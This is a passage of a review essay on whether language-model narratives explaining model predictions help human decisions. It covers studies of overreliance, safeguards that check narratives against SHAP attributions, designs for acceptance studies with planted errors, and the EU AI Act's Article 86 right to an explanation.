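LLM judges may not act as operators would. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and an LLM judge predicted a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions, and they agreed only about 60% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues think fluent prose may sway people more easily than it sways LLM judges. But the judges in their study always had the SHAP values too, and an operator who cannot read those values has more to gain from a translation into words.

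The explainer models in this experiment also had the readings and the week of the year, but did not point out that the readings didn't fit the week. Lukassen and colleagues leave open whether the prompt was too narrow or the language models weren't capable enough. A newer model instructed to look for strange inputs might well point out the mismatch.

### People also follow the model more

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found similar results with human participants. Explanations of varying persuasiveness did not meaningfully improve average accuracy over the prediction alone. They made people follow the predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and less consistent, which would matter to anyone handling an alarm.

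In another experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Performance therefore improved, but the paper warns against taking this as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. If the advice is usually right, following more of it raises the score.

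The effect of an explanation can also depend on what the model recommends. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment by researchers affiliated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington, in which people screened proposals and their decisions were compared with four experts' verdicts. A recommendation to pass or reject, given without an explanation, brought people closer to the experts, but adding a language model's explanation removed that improvement. When the model recommended rejection, the explanation made people more likely to reject, so they let through fewer weak proposals but also turned down more good ones. An organisation that loses more by accepting a weak proposal than by rejecting a good one might still prefer the explanations.

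Letting people ask their own questions doesn't necessarily prevent overreliance. A study by He and colleagues compared dashboards with conversational interfaces, some of which used a language model. Feustel, Rach and colleagues report in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* that the conversations improved understanding and trust but risked increasing overreliance. The good results in the TalkToModel study are consistent with these findings because that study involved no decisions.

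### Planners who welcomed the reasons

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) studied people who make shift-scheduling decisions as part of their job or live with the results. Twelve ward managers and four nurses at a hospital reviewed suggested changes to a shift plan, such as giving someone a day off when the ward would be overstaffed. They saw six suggestions with explanations and six without, and accepted or declined each one.

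The suggestions came from a rule-based program that adds up penalties for staffing gaps and broken rules, then looks for changes that reduce the total. Each explanation named the penalty that the change would reduce most, for example "reduction of overstaffing". The explanations therefore came directly from the calculation, without a language model.

In interviews, 11 of the 16 participants called the explanations meaningful and useful, and several said explanations would make them more willing to act on the advice. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Their confidence in their decisions was also nearly the same, at 5.75 and 5.69 out of 7, and the trust questionnaire showed no significant difference. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. It also did not establish which suggestions were good, so it cannot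 show whether the explanations changed the quality of the decisions.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the participants looked. With explanations, the median share of viewing time on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. But participants may have checked the plan less even though they still needed to, for example to notice that a suggested change leaves a shift without its most experienced nurse. Some of the difference in viewing time is unavoidable, because explanations take time to read.

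### Well-rated explanations that did not teach

An explanation might also teach operators something they can apply later. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with fault-finding in electrical circuits. Each circuit had one faulty part, and participants had to choose the first test to run. The best choice rules out half the possible locations whatever the result. A learning program had worked out this strategy from example circuits and written it as logical rules, which a set of language models then explained in plain English.

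LLM judges rated explanations from this process above the hand-written templates that had helped people learn in earlier research. The researchers still had experts check the best-rated texts before using them. For one of the three learning tasks, they passed over other high-scoring explanations because these ignored the circuit's structure.

The trial had 144 participants. Forty learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Everyone then chose tests for circuits, water pipes and ordered lists, which all reward the same strategy. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks.

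Among the 56 people who had done well on their first attempt, those given the expert explanations did better on circuits than the other two groups. The language models' explanations gave this subgroup no advantage over learning alone. The researchers treat the finding as exploratory, and the expert group also had fewer people. They suggest that length explains the difference. The experts wrote the central rule and little else, while the language models wrote longer, more structured texts that may have been harder to follow than the problem itself. The LLM judges were told to reward depth and detail.

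### One kind of explanation, two results

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a grid, and on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In the main experiments, the AI answered six of the ten questions correctly, and each condition had 20 participants, all students in technical subjects.

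| Task and support | Followed correct advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
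| LSAT, probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people who read an explanation recovered from 13 of 80 wrong answers, compared with 30 of 80 for people who saw probabilities. In April, the researchers presented this as evidence that fluent explanations hide a model's errors. In August, they revised the paper and retitled it *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that in the revised analysis, differences in recovery among the four kinds of AI support fell just short of significance (p = .055).

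The first version gave the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy in both tasks, which suggests that someone copied one result over the other. The revised conclusion is more cautious and easier to defend. The gap in recovery may well be real, but a study with 20 people per group can't establish it.

Even if it is real, the better display depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose people followed correct advice and recovered from wrong advice at the rates in the table, whatever the model's accuracy. Probabilities would then give better results for a model that is right 60% of the time, as here. Above about 72%, explanations would give better results, because the model would be wrong less often and people shown explanations would follow more of its correct advice, though they would still catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

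An earlier experiment with 27 students measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately. The students solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap, an image that highlights the areas with the most influence on the answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, then fell slightly to 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed at about 3.6 out of 5 after the answer and rose to 3.8 after the explanation. The students had already answered twice before they saw the explanation, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

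The LSAT results are the strongest evidence for explanations in this group of studies. People who read the language model's explanations followed more of the correct advice and also caught more of the wrong advice, so they were not just deferring to it. They outperformed both the AI alone, which scored 60%, and people who read explanations by LSAT experts.

On both tasks, participants gave the highest ratings to the display that worked best. On the LSAT, they rated the language model's explanations highest for clarity, understanding and trust. On the puzzles, they rated the probabilities highest, and those led to the best accuracy. The abstract of the paper's first version calls such ratings poor predictors of performance. That fits the rise in confidence among the 27 students, but it doesn't fit the comparison between displays.

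### Experts with something to look at

Explanations have also helped domain experts. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) describes two preregistered experiments, one with factory workers inspecting electronic products for defects and one with radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a heatmap. Those with heatmaps did better, with a reported gain of 7.7 percentage points.

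A heatmap can improve an expert's decisions without making the AI itself more accurate. *Explainable AI improves task performance* argues that experts can compare the heatmap with what they know, and so confirm a correct prediction or overrule a wrong one. For example, if the highlighted area contains only a harmless reflection, a trained inspector can dismiss the alarm. Likewise, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice marked the area of the X-ray that had determined the prediction.

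Language can direct attention in a similar way. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether a person or an AI had written short texts. Language models supplied hints that began "Look for" and named a feature of the text, without giving a verdict. At first, the hints didn't help. Across 21,263 decisions, the 2,452 volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, about what they would get by guessing.

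The researchers then used those decisions to train a simulator that predicts how people will respond to a given text and hint. They trained another language model, Qwen 3.6, to write hints that the simulator expected to lead to correct decisions:

reward = max(1 + ln q, −5)

Here q is the predicted probability that a person will choose correctly. The reward for a hint is about 0.9 if q is 0.9, 0.3 if q is 0.5 and −1.3 if q is 0.1, so hints that would mislead people get the largest penalties. In a new experiment, people given these hints were right 63.7% of the time, 8 to 12 percentage points more often than people given hints from other training methods, including one that rewarded the hints an LLM judge preferred.

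This is good evidence that developers can train explanations to be useful, and that this works better than training them to please a judge. It does not show that the explanations were faithful, because the reward depends only on what people decide. A hint that gave away the right answer through its tone or choice of features would still score well. The method would also be hard to use for fault prediction, since a plant might wait months to learn which decisions were correct, and few plants have thousands of volunteers.

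People may also undervalue explanations that would help them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI's predictions of default risk. In one experiment, they undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and improved their accuracy. In another, participants whose bonus depended on repayment wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. Those who saw such a penalty were more likely to override the most profitable recommendation. These explanations made decisions worse as measured by profit, but a bank with a legal duty not to discriminate might judge the decisions differently.

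### What the reader can check

The successful explanations mostly pointed to something the reader could examine. If an LSAT explanation is that an argument confuses correlation with cause, for example, the reader can check the passage for that error. A heatmap marks a particular spot on the circuit board for the inspector to examine. In the household experiment, however, the narrative restated numbers the judge already had and included nothing the judge could use to test whether the consumption record was right.

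Whether people can check an explanation matters, and so does how much effort checking takes. The visual puzzles were also on the screen, but to check a verbal explanation, people had to turn its words back into shapes and positions. Cohen and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for the different results, alongside differences in the models and in the quality of the explanations. This reason is consistent with five maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), with 731 participants in total. As SmarterArticles recounts them, people weighed the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit, and their overreliance changed with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. *Is That Clear?* cites related chatbot research in which explanations increased reliance but links to sources helped people reject wrong answers.

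Being able to check an explanation does not guarantee a better decision. The fraud analysts could look up every feature that SHAP highlighted, but this did not help them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses data from expert dermatologists, who could see the skin lesion but did no better with explanations than with the AI's advice alone. Experts may already be looking at the right evidence, so they learn nothing new from an explanation that points to it. Or the explanation may point to something that doesn't settle the question. For example, a billing address in another country is easy to confirm, but many honest customers have one.

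People also don't always make the checks they could make. Feustel and colleagues showed 20 raters the original output of an explanation method, such as SHAP, with two answers to a user's question, one from a template and one from a GPT model. They told the raters to treat any added information as incorrect. Experts judged the GPT model's answers less accurate than the template answers, while lay raters judged them more accurate. Raters within each group barely agreed on accuracy, so this difference is weak evidence about the answers themselves. But it suggests that showing the source next to the text does little to protect readers who don't know how to compare the two.

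In all the successful cases, the reader checked whether the decision was correct, not whether the explanation accurately described how the model reached it. An inspector who finds a crack in the highlighted area has confirmed that the board is faulty, but has learned little about why the classifier rejected it. The classifier may have reacted to the lighting, and an inaccurate heatmap could still have led the inspector to the crack.

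None of the experiments with practitioners described here used a language model's narrative of another model's attribution, so it is uncertain how far the gains would carry over to such narratives. An LSAT explanation argues for an answer, and a bad argument can expose a wrong answer, whereas a narrative about SHAP values only reports what moved a score. An engineer who checks the pump may find a loose sensor, but that check won't reveal that the narrative reversed the sign of a SHAP value.

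## Checks that tie the explanation to the model

Catching a reversed sign requires checking the narrative against the attribution or the explained model, so the most reliable checks run before the narrative reaches the engineer. Later checks change what the engineer sees alongside the text, or when the engineer sees it.

### Limiting what the explainer model may write

Designers can make a language model fill in a form instead of writing freely. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs*, did this in a system that looks for attacks on a water treatment plant. The system first checks each 30-second stretch of sensor data against written rules. If none matches, a language model must answer in a fixed format, with fields for the type of attack, its likely paths, countermeasures and a confidence score. One program rejects answers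 that break the format, and another rejects proposed attacks that are physically impossible given the state of the equipment.

A form for the pump could have one line per feature, with a name from an approved list, a direction ("raised" or "lowered") and a number. This would keep out the motor current, which the formula doesn't use, and leave no room for remarks about worn seals. But the form would accept either direction for the hours since service, including the wrong one. It is safer for software to copy the names, directions and numbers from the attribution, so that the explainer model supplies only the linking words. The prose will be stiffer, though in Hong and Roth's experiment a fixed template helped readers predict the model more than a fluent rewrite did.

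Checking whether an explanation is physically possible suits an attack detector, because the type of attack is a claim about the plant. The same check would be wrong for a narrative about a fault predictor, because that narrative describes the model. "The long gap since service lowered the estimate" sounds physically wrong but is true of the model, so a plausibility filter could remove the statement the engineer most needs.

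### Comparing the text with the attribution before display

Researchers have mostly used extractors to score narratives after an experiment. A plant could run the same comparison on every narrative before displaying it and hold back any with a wrong value, sign or rank. The extractor should preferably come from a different company than the explainer model. Van den Bulck and colleagues chose theirs that way because language models tend to favour text from their own family.

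Suppose a plant generates 1,000 narratives and 40 contain a reversed sign. If the check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it stops 36 bad narratives and lets 4 through. It also stops 48 good ones, so most of its warnings are false alarms. The plant needs a substitute for the 84 blocked narratives, such as a template or the ordinary chart. It can also rerun the explainer model, but each new attempt could introduce an error that the extractor misses.

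This comparison doesn't cover added causes or advice, and it can't detect a misleading attribution. For some claims, software can also run a deletion test on the explained model and block the text if the output moves in a direction that contradicts the claim.

### A workflow with reference cases

*A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (Dou and Cao, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these checks. The system explains why one card transaction has a different risk score from similar ones, a question fraud analysts often ask.

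Software first looks for similar transactions in the historical data. It standardises each feature, so that z is the number of standard deviations from the average, and calculates the distance between transactions i and j over all p features:

d(i, j) = √[ (1/p) × Σ (zᵢₖ − zⱼₖ)² ]

It keeps only transactions whose risk score differs from the target's by at least 0.2 and selects the ten nearest as references. Then it compares the target's SHAP value for each feature k with the average among the K references:

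Δφᵢₖ = φᵢₖ − (1/K) × Σ φⱼₖ

Suppose we compare the pump with ten reference pumps that also run at 70 degrees and 3 mm/s but have gone the average 500 hours since service. Their risk is 45%.

| | This pump | Reference pumps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Vibration | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Hours since service | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Predicted risk | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

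Because SHAP values add up to the model's output, the differences in SHAP values add up to the gap in output. Here the whole gap comes from the hours. The comparison also makes the wear narrative harder to write, since neglect is an unlikely reason for a pump to have a lower risk than its neighbours.

Next, the software gives each piece of evidence an identifier. The language model may use only this evidence and must cite it. A validator then checks the diagnosis for its format, citations and stated limitations, and for the labels that compare this case with the model's general behaviour. The validator is an ordinary program that always gives the same verdict on the same text. If a diagnosis fails, the language model gets the list of errors and one more attempt.

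Dou and Cao tested the workflow on simulated card payments scored by an XGBoost model with 15 features. GPT-5.6 Sol, working inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explained 300 transactions three times with the workflow and three times without it. Both conditions had the same prompt, model files and data.

| Share of 900 runs | Without the workflow | With the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a set of reference transactions | 43.2% | 100% |
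| References met the score-gap rule | 1.8% | 100% |
| Used SHAP | 52.8% | 100% |
| Compared the case with the model's general behaviour | 0.8% | 100% |
| Linked claims to evidence records | 0% | 100% |

The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because only the workflow included instructions for these steps and specified the 0.2 gap and the evidence identifiers. The table therefore shows that GPT-5.6 Sol followed a detailed procedure in all 900 runs, which matters for auditing, but it doesn't show how many of the other explanations were false.

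For one transaction with a risk score of 0.93, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone picked references that also averaged 0.93 and named the transaction amount as the strongest factor. With the workflow, the references averaged 0.38. The amount had raised their scores too, so it couldn't explain much of the gap between their scores and the transaction's. The main differences were in the customer's average spending over the past day and week. Both answers may describe the model correctly, but only the one produced with the workflow answers the analyst's question.

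The validator's error rate is unknown. In a separate test, it passed all 39 statements in three sound diagnoses and rejected deliberately invalid ones, but Dou and Cao don't say how many invalid ones they tried or what was wrong with them. A sentence can also cite the right record but misreport it. "The long gap raised the risk" could cite the correct SHAP value and still be false, so a validator for narratives must also check that the stated direction matches the value.

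Dou and Cao say that an explanation that passes agrees with the recorded evidence but may not be correct for the business. The software also confirms that the SHAP values add up to the model's output, but this check wouldn't reveal an unsuitable baseline. The references aren't always close, either. For a low-risk transaction, only 486 candidates met the score-gap rule, compared with about 67,000 for a high-risk one, and the ten the software selected were more than twice as far away. No analysts took part, so the study did not test whether these diagnoses improve decisions.

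### What the operator sees beside the text

Even after these checks, some false narratives will reach the operator. If the display also shows the attribution, as in Rezaei and colleagues' dashboard, an engineer can check the phrase "raised the risk" against the −0.20 beside it. This works only for people who can read the number, and Feustel and colleagues' lay raters seem to have gained little from a similar display. Designers can make the comparison easier by marking each SHAP value and the passage about it in the same colour, as in a figure from Van den Bulck and colleagues' paper. But if the attribution itself is misleading, the narrative will agree with it and the engineer will see nothing wrong.

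An out-of-distribution input needs a different warning, because the text and the attribution can both be correct while the prediction is worthless. Lukassen and colleagues found that narratives halved the detection of corrupted inputs. They proposed, but didn't test, a separate signal based on the range of the training data, shown before the narrative so that fluent prose can't obscure it.

For the pump, such a signal could flag any reading below the 1st or above the 99th percentile of the training data. A loose vibration sensor reading 0 mm/s would trigger it immediately. However, each normal reading also has a 2% chance of falling outside these limits. With three independent features, about 6% of normal pumps would trigger a warning, and with 15, 26% would. Moving the limits to the most extreme 0.1% at each end would reduce the 26% to about 3%, but the signal would then miss milder faults.

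Limits on single features could also miss the kind of corruption in the household experiment, because a reading far too low for January may be ordinary for July. Seasonal limits would catch more of these corrupted readings, but the training data covered only 140 weeks, or fewer than three winters.

Another safeguard is to have operators record a decision before they see the score or the narrative. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Lukassen and colleagues recommend trying such designs and cite *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos report that these designs can reduce overreliance.

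An engineer who writes "inspect, 1,500 hours without service" before reading the wear narrative will notice that a 25% risk doesn't fit that decision. One who reads the narrative first may never form a separate view. The recorded decisions also show what engineers would have done on their own, which an acceptance rate doesn't. But deciding first can't reveal a reversed sign, and an engineer who already suspects wear may take the narrative as confirmation.

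The procedure also takes time. Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud analysts were much slower without the risk score. A plant might therefore reserve the procedure for costly decisions or for scores near the inspection limit.

### Using a model that people can read

A plant could avoid much of this by choosing an explained model simple enough to read, such as the pump formula. Anyone who knows what the terms mean can see the minus sign in front of the hours since service, ask where it came from, and have it removed if it only reflects an old servicing policy. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma rule in much the same way.

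If the plant still wants narratives, a readable model removes one of the two sources of error in the earlier calculation. Software can take the sign straight from the weight in the formula, so the share of correct signs rises from about 89% to 98.6%.

The usual objection is that simple models predict less accurately, as Caruana and colleagues' logistic regression did. The size of the loss depends on the task, so a plant has to train both kinds of model and count the extra missed failures and wasted visits. There may be no loss on some tasks. In the water plant study, written rules combined with a language model found all four simulated attacks and raised no false alarms on the normal data tested, while a standard learned detector missed several attacks. However, Kampourakis and colleagues wrote the rules for those four kinds of attack and left other attacks in the dataset out of the comparison.

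People can also read a rule without understanding it. One of the plant's rules reports a drifting tank-level sensor if the slope exceeds both 0.004 and 1.2 times the standard deviation, the standard deviation is between 0.005 and 0.06, the readings are not too flat, and there is enough history. An operator can check each condition but may not know why the multiplier is 1.2 rather than 2. A formula with 15 features and several interactions would be even harder to understand. An engineer can also read the pump formula correctly but mistake it for advice on servicing.

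### Repairing the acceptance study

Most acceptance studies can't show whether readers notice errors, because they don't vary whether the narratives are true. Researchers can fix this by including both faithful narratives and ones with planted errors, and reporting acceptance of each kind.

Researchers would start with past cases with known outcomes, so that nobody acts on a deliberate error in a live plant. They would check a set of narratives against the attribution and the explained model, then make a second version of each with one change, such as "raised" for "lowered", keeping the length and style the same. Each engineer would see the cases in random order, with only one version of each, and decide whether to accept the explanation and what to do about the pump.

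Suppose engineers accept 90% of the faithful narratives and 84% of the false ones, and that 10% of the narratives in real use are false. If e is the share that are false, t the acceptance rate for faithful narratives and f the acceptance rate for false ones, then:

share of accepted narratives that are false = (e × f) / [e × f + (1 − e) × t]

This gives 0.084 / (0.084 + 0.81), so 9.4% of the accepted narratives are false. The share was 10% before the engineers reviewed them, so their review barely reduced it. A conventional study would report only that the engineers accepted 89% of the narratives.

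The table shows other possible results, again with 10% of the narratives false. The last row shows an automatic check with the error rates from the earlier example.

| | Faithful narratives accepted | False narratives accepted | False share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, as above | 90% | 84% | 9.4% |
| Engineers who reject half the false ones | 90% | 50% | 5.8% |
| Engineers who prefer plausible falsehoods | 90% | 95% | 10.5% |
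| Automatic check | 95% | 10% | 1.2% |

In the third row, approval makes matters slightly worse, because the false narratives fit the engineers' expectations better than the true ones.

The acceptance rate for explanations with planted errors will depend on which errors the researchers plant. Engineers will probably catch a misstated temperature more often than a reversed sign, and averaging the two would hide how often they miss the reversed sign, so each kind of error needs its own acceptance rate. The planted errors should also resemble those that explainer models make, most of which present a surprising contribution as an expected one.

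Such a study needs about 490 independent judgments of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 84% at the usual 5% significance level. Ten engineers judging 98 narratives each would provide 980 judgments, but judgments by the same person aren't fully independent, so more engineers would be better. Planting errors in half of the narratives keeps the number of judgments needed low, but it may make the engineers more suspicious than they are at work. Planting fewer errors would reduce this effect but require more judgments.

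The placebo experiment by Lukassen and colleagues comes close to this design. Its LLM judges were about as confident with a narrative about the wrong week as with one about the right week, although they had the right week's SHAP values and could have noticed the mismatch. But the judges were estimating the forecast's error, not deciding whether to accept the explanation, and a narrative about the wrong week is a much cruder fault than a single reversed sign. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also created false narratives deliberately, but they used them to test an automatic check rather than readers.

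Planted errors can also test the safeguards. Suppose half the engineers see the attribution beside the text and the other half see only the text. The display works if the first group accepts fewer of the false narratives, say 40% compared with 84%. If both groups accept 84%, the display isn't helping engineers catch the errors, even if they like it.

### What Article 86 requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The current text is on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page.

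Under the Act, the organisation that used the system (the "deployer") must explain the decision. A bank, for example, must give a rejected applicant "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It can't refer the applicant to the company that supplied its credit scorer or its language model instead.

The right in Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which, as Van den Bulck and colleagues note, includes credit scoring, education and employment. It excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of the annex. The right also belongs to the affected person, not the operator, so an engineer can't use it to demand a better explanation of a pump's score.

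Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about certain automated decisions, which may limit the practical effect of Article 86, according to a commentary on the AlgoSoc website.

The starting date is harder to state, but on the wording, Article 86 already applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside those sections, in Chapter IX. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms that the general starting date remains 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also reads the amendments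 as leaving the date unchanged for obligations they don't specifically address.

A bank could use two provisions to argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to its credit scorer. First, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the postponed sections, so the bank might claim that its scorer isn't yet legally high-risk. Second, the amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly after that, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The bank could argue that this exemption covers Article 86 too. But according to the regulation's preamble, the exemption is mainly meant to give suppliers more time, which has little to do with an applicant's right to an explanation from the bank. How these provisions fit together is open to interpretation, and the GDPR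 right doesn't depend on the answer.

It is unclear whether a narrative that applicants accept, but that misdescribes the model, could satisfy Article 86. The article mentions neither faithfulness nor satisfaction, so good ratings from applicants would at most be evidence that an explanation was clear. The harder questions are whether a false explanation can be "meaningful", and whether it can give the main elements of a decision while getting the direction of their effect wrong.

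The consumer group BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation must let people detect mistakes, recognise violations of their rights and decide whether to complain. It relies on the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, about a woman refused a phone contract because an algorithm had judged her financially unreliable. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles" that led to her result. The case was decided under the GDPR, and extending it to Article 86 is BEUC's interpretation. The argument is persuasive because both rights require meaningful information about a decision already made.

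On this reading, a narrative that reverses the sign of a main factor should fail. An applicant who reads that a "critical" credit history counted against them, when it had helped, will contest the wrong thing. A narrative that swaps the second and third factors might still pass, since the applicant would learn the main elements and their direction. It is less clear whether a narrative would pass if it matched SHAP values that misdescribed the model, because the bank would have reported its evidence accurately but not the procedure that produced the result.

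An applicant could rarely prove any of this from the text alone. A regulator or court could check the narrative the applicant read against the inputs, the attribution and the model version behind it, but only if the bank had stored them.
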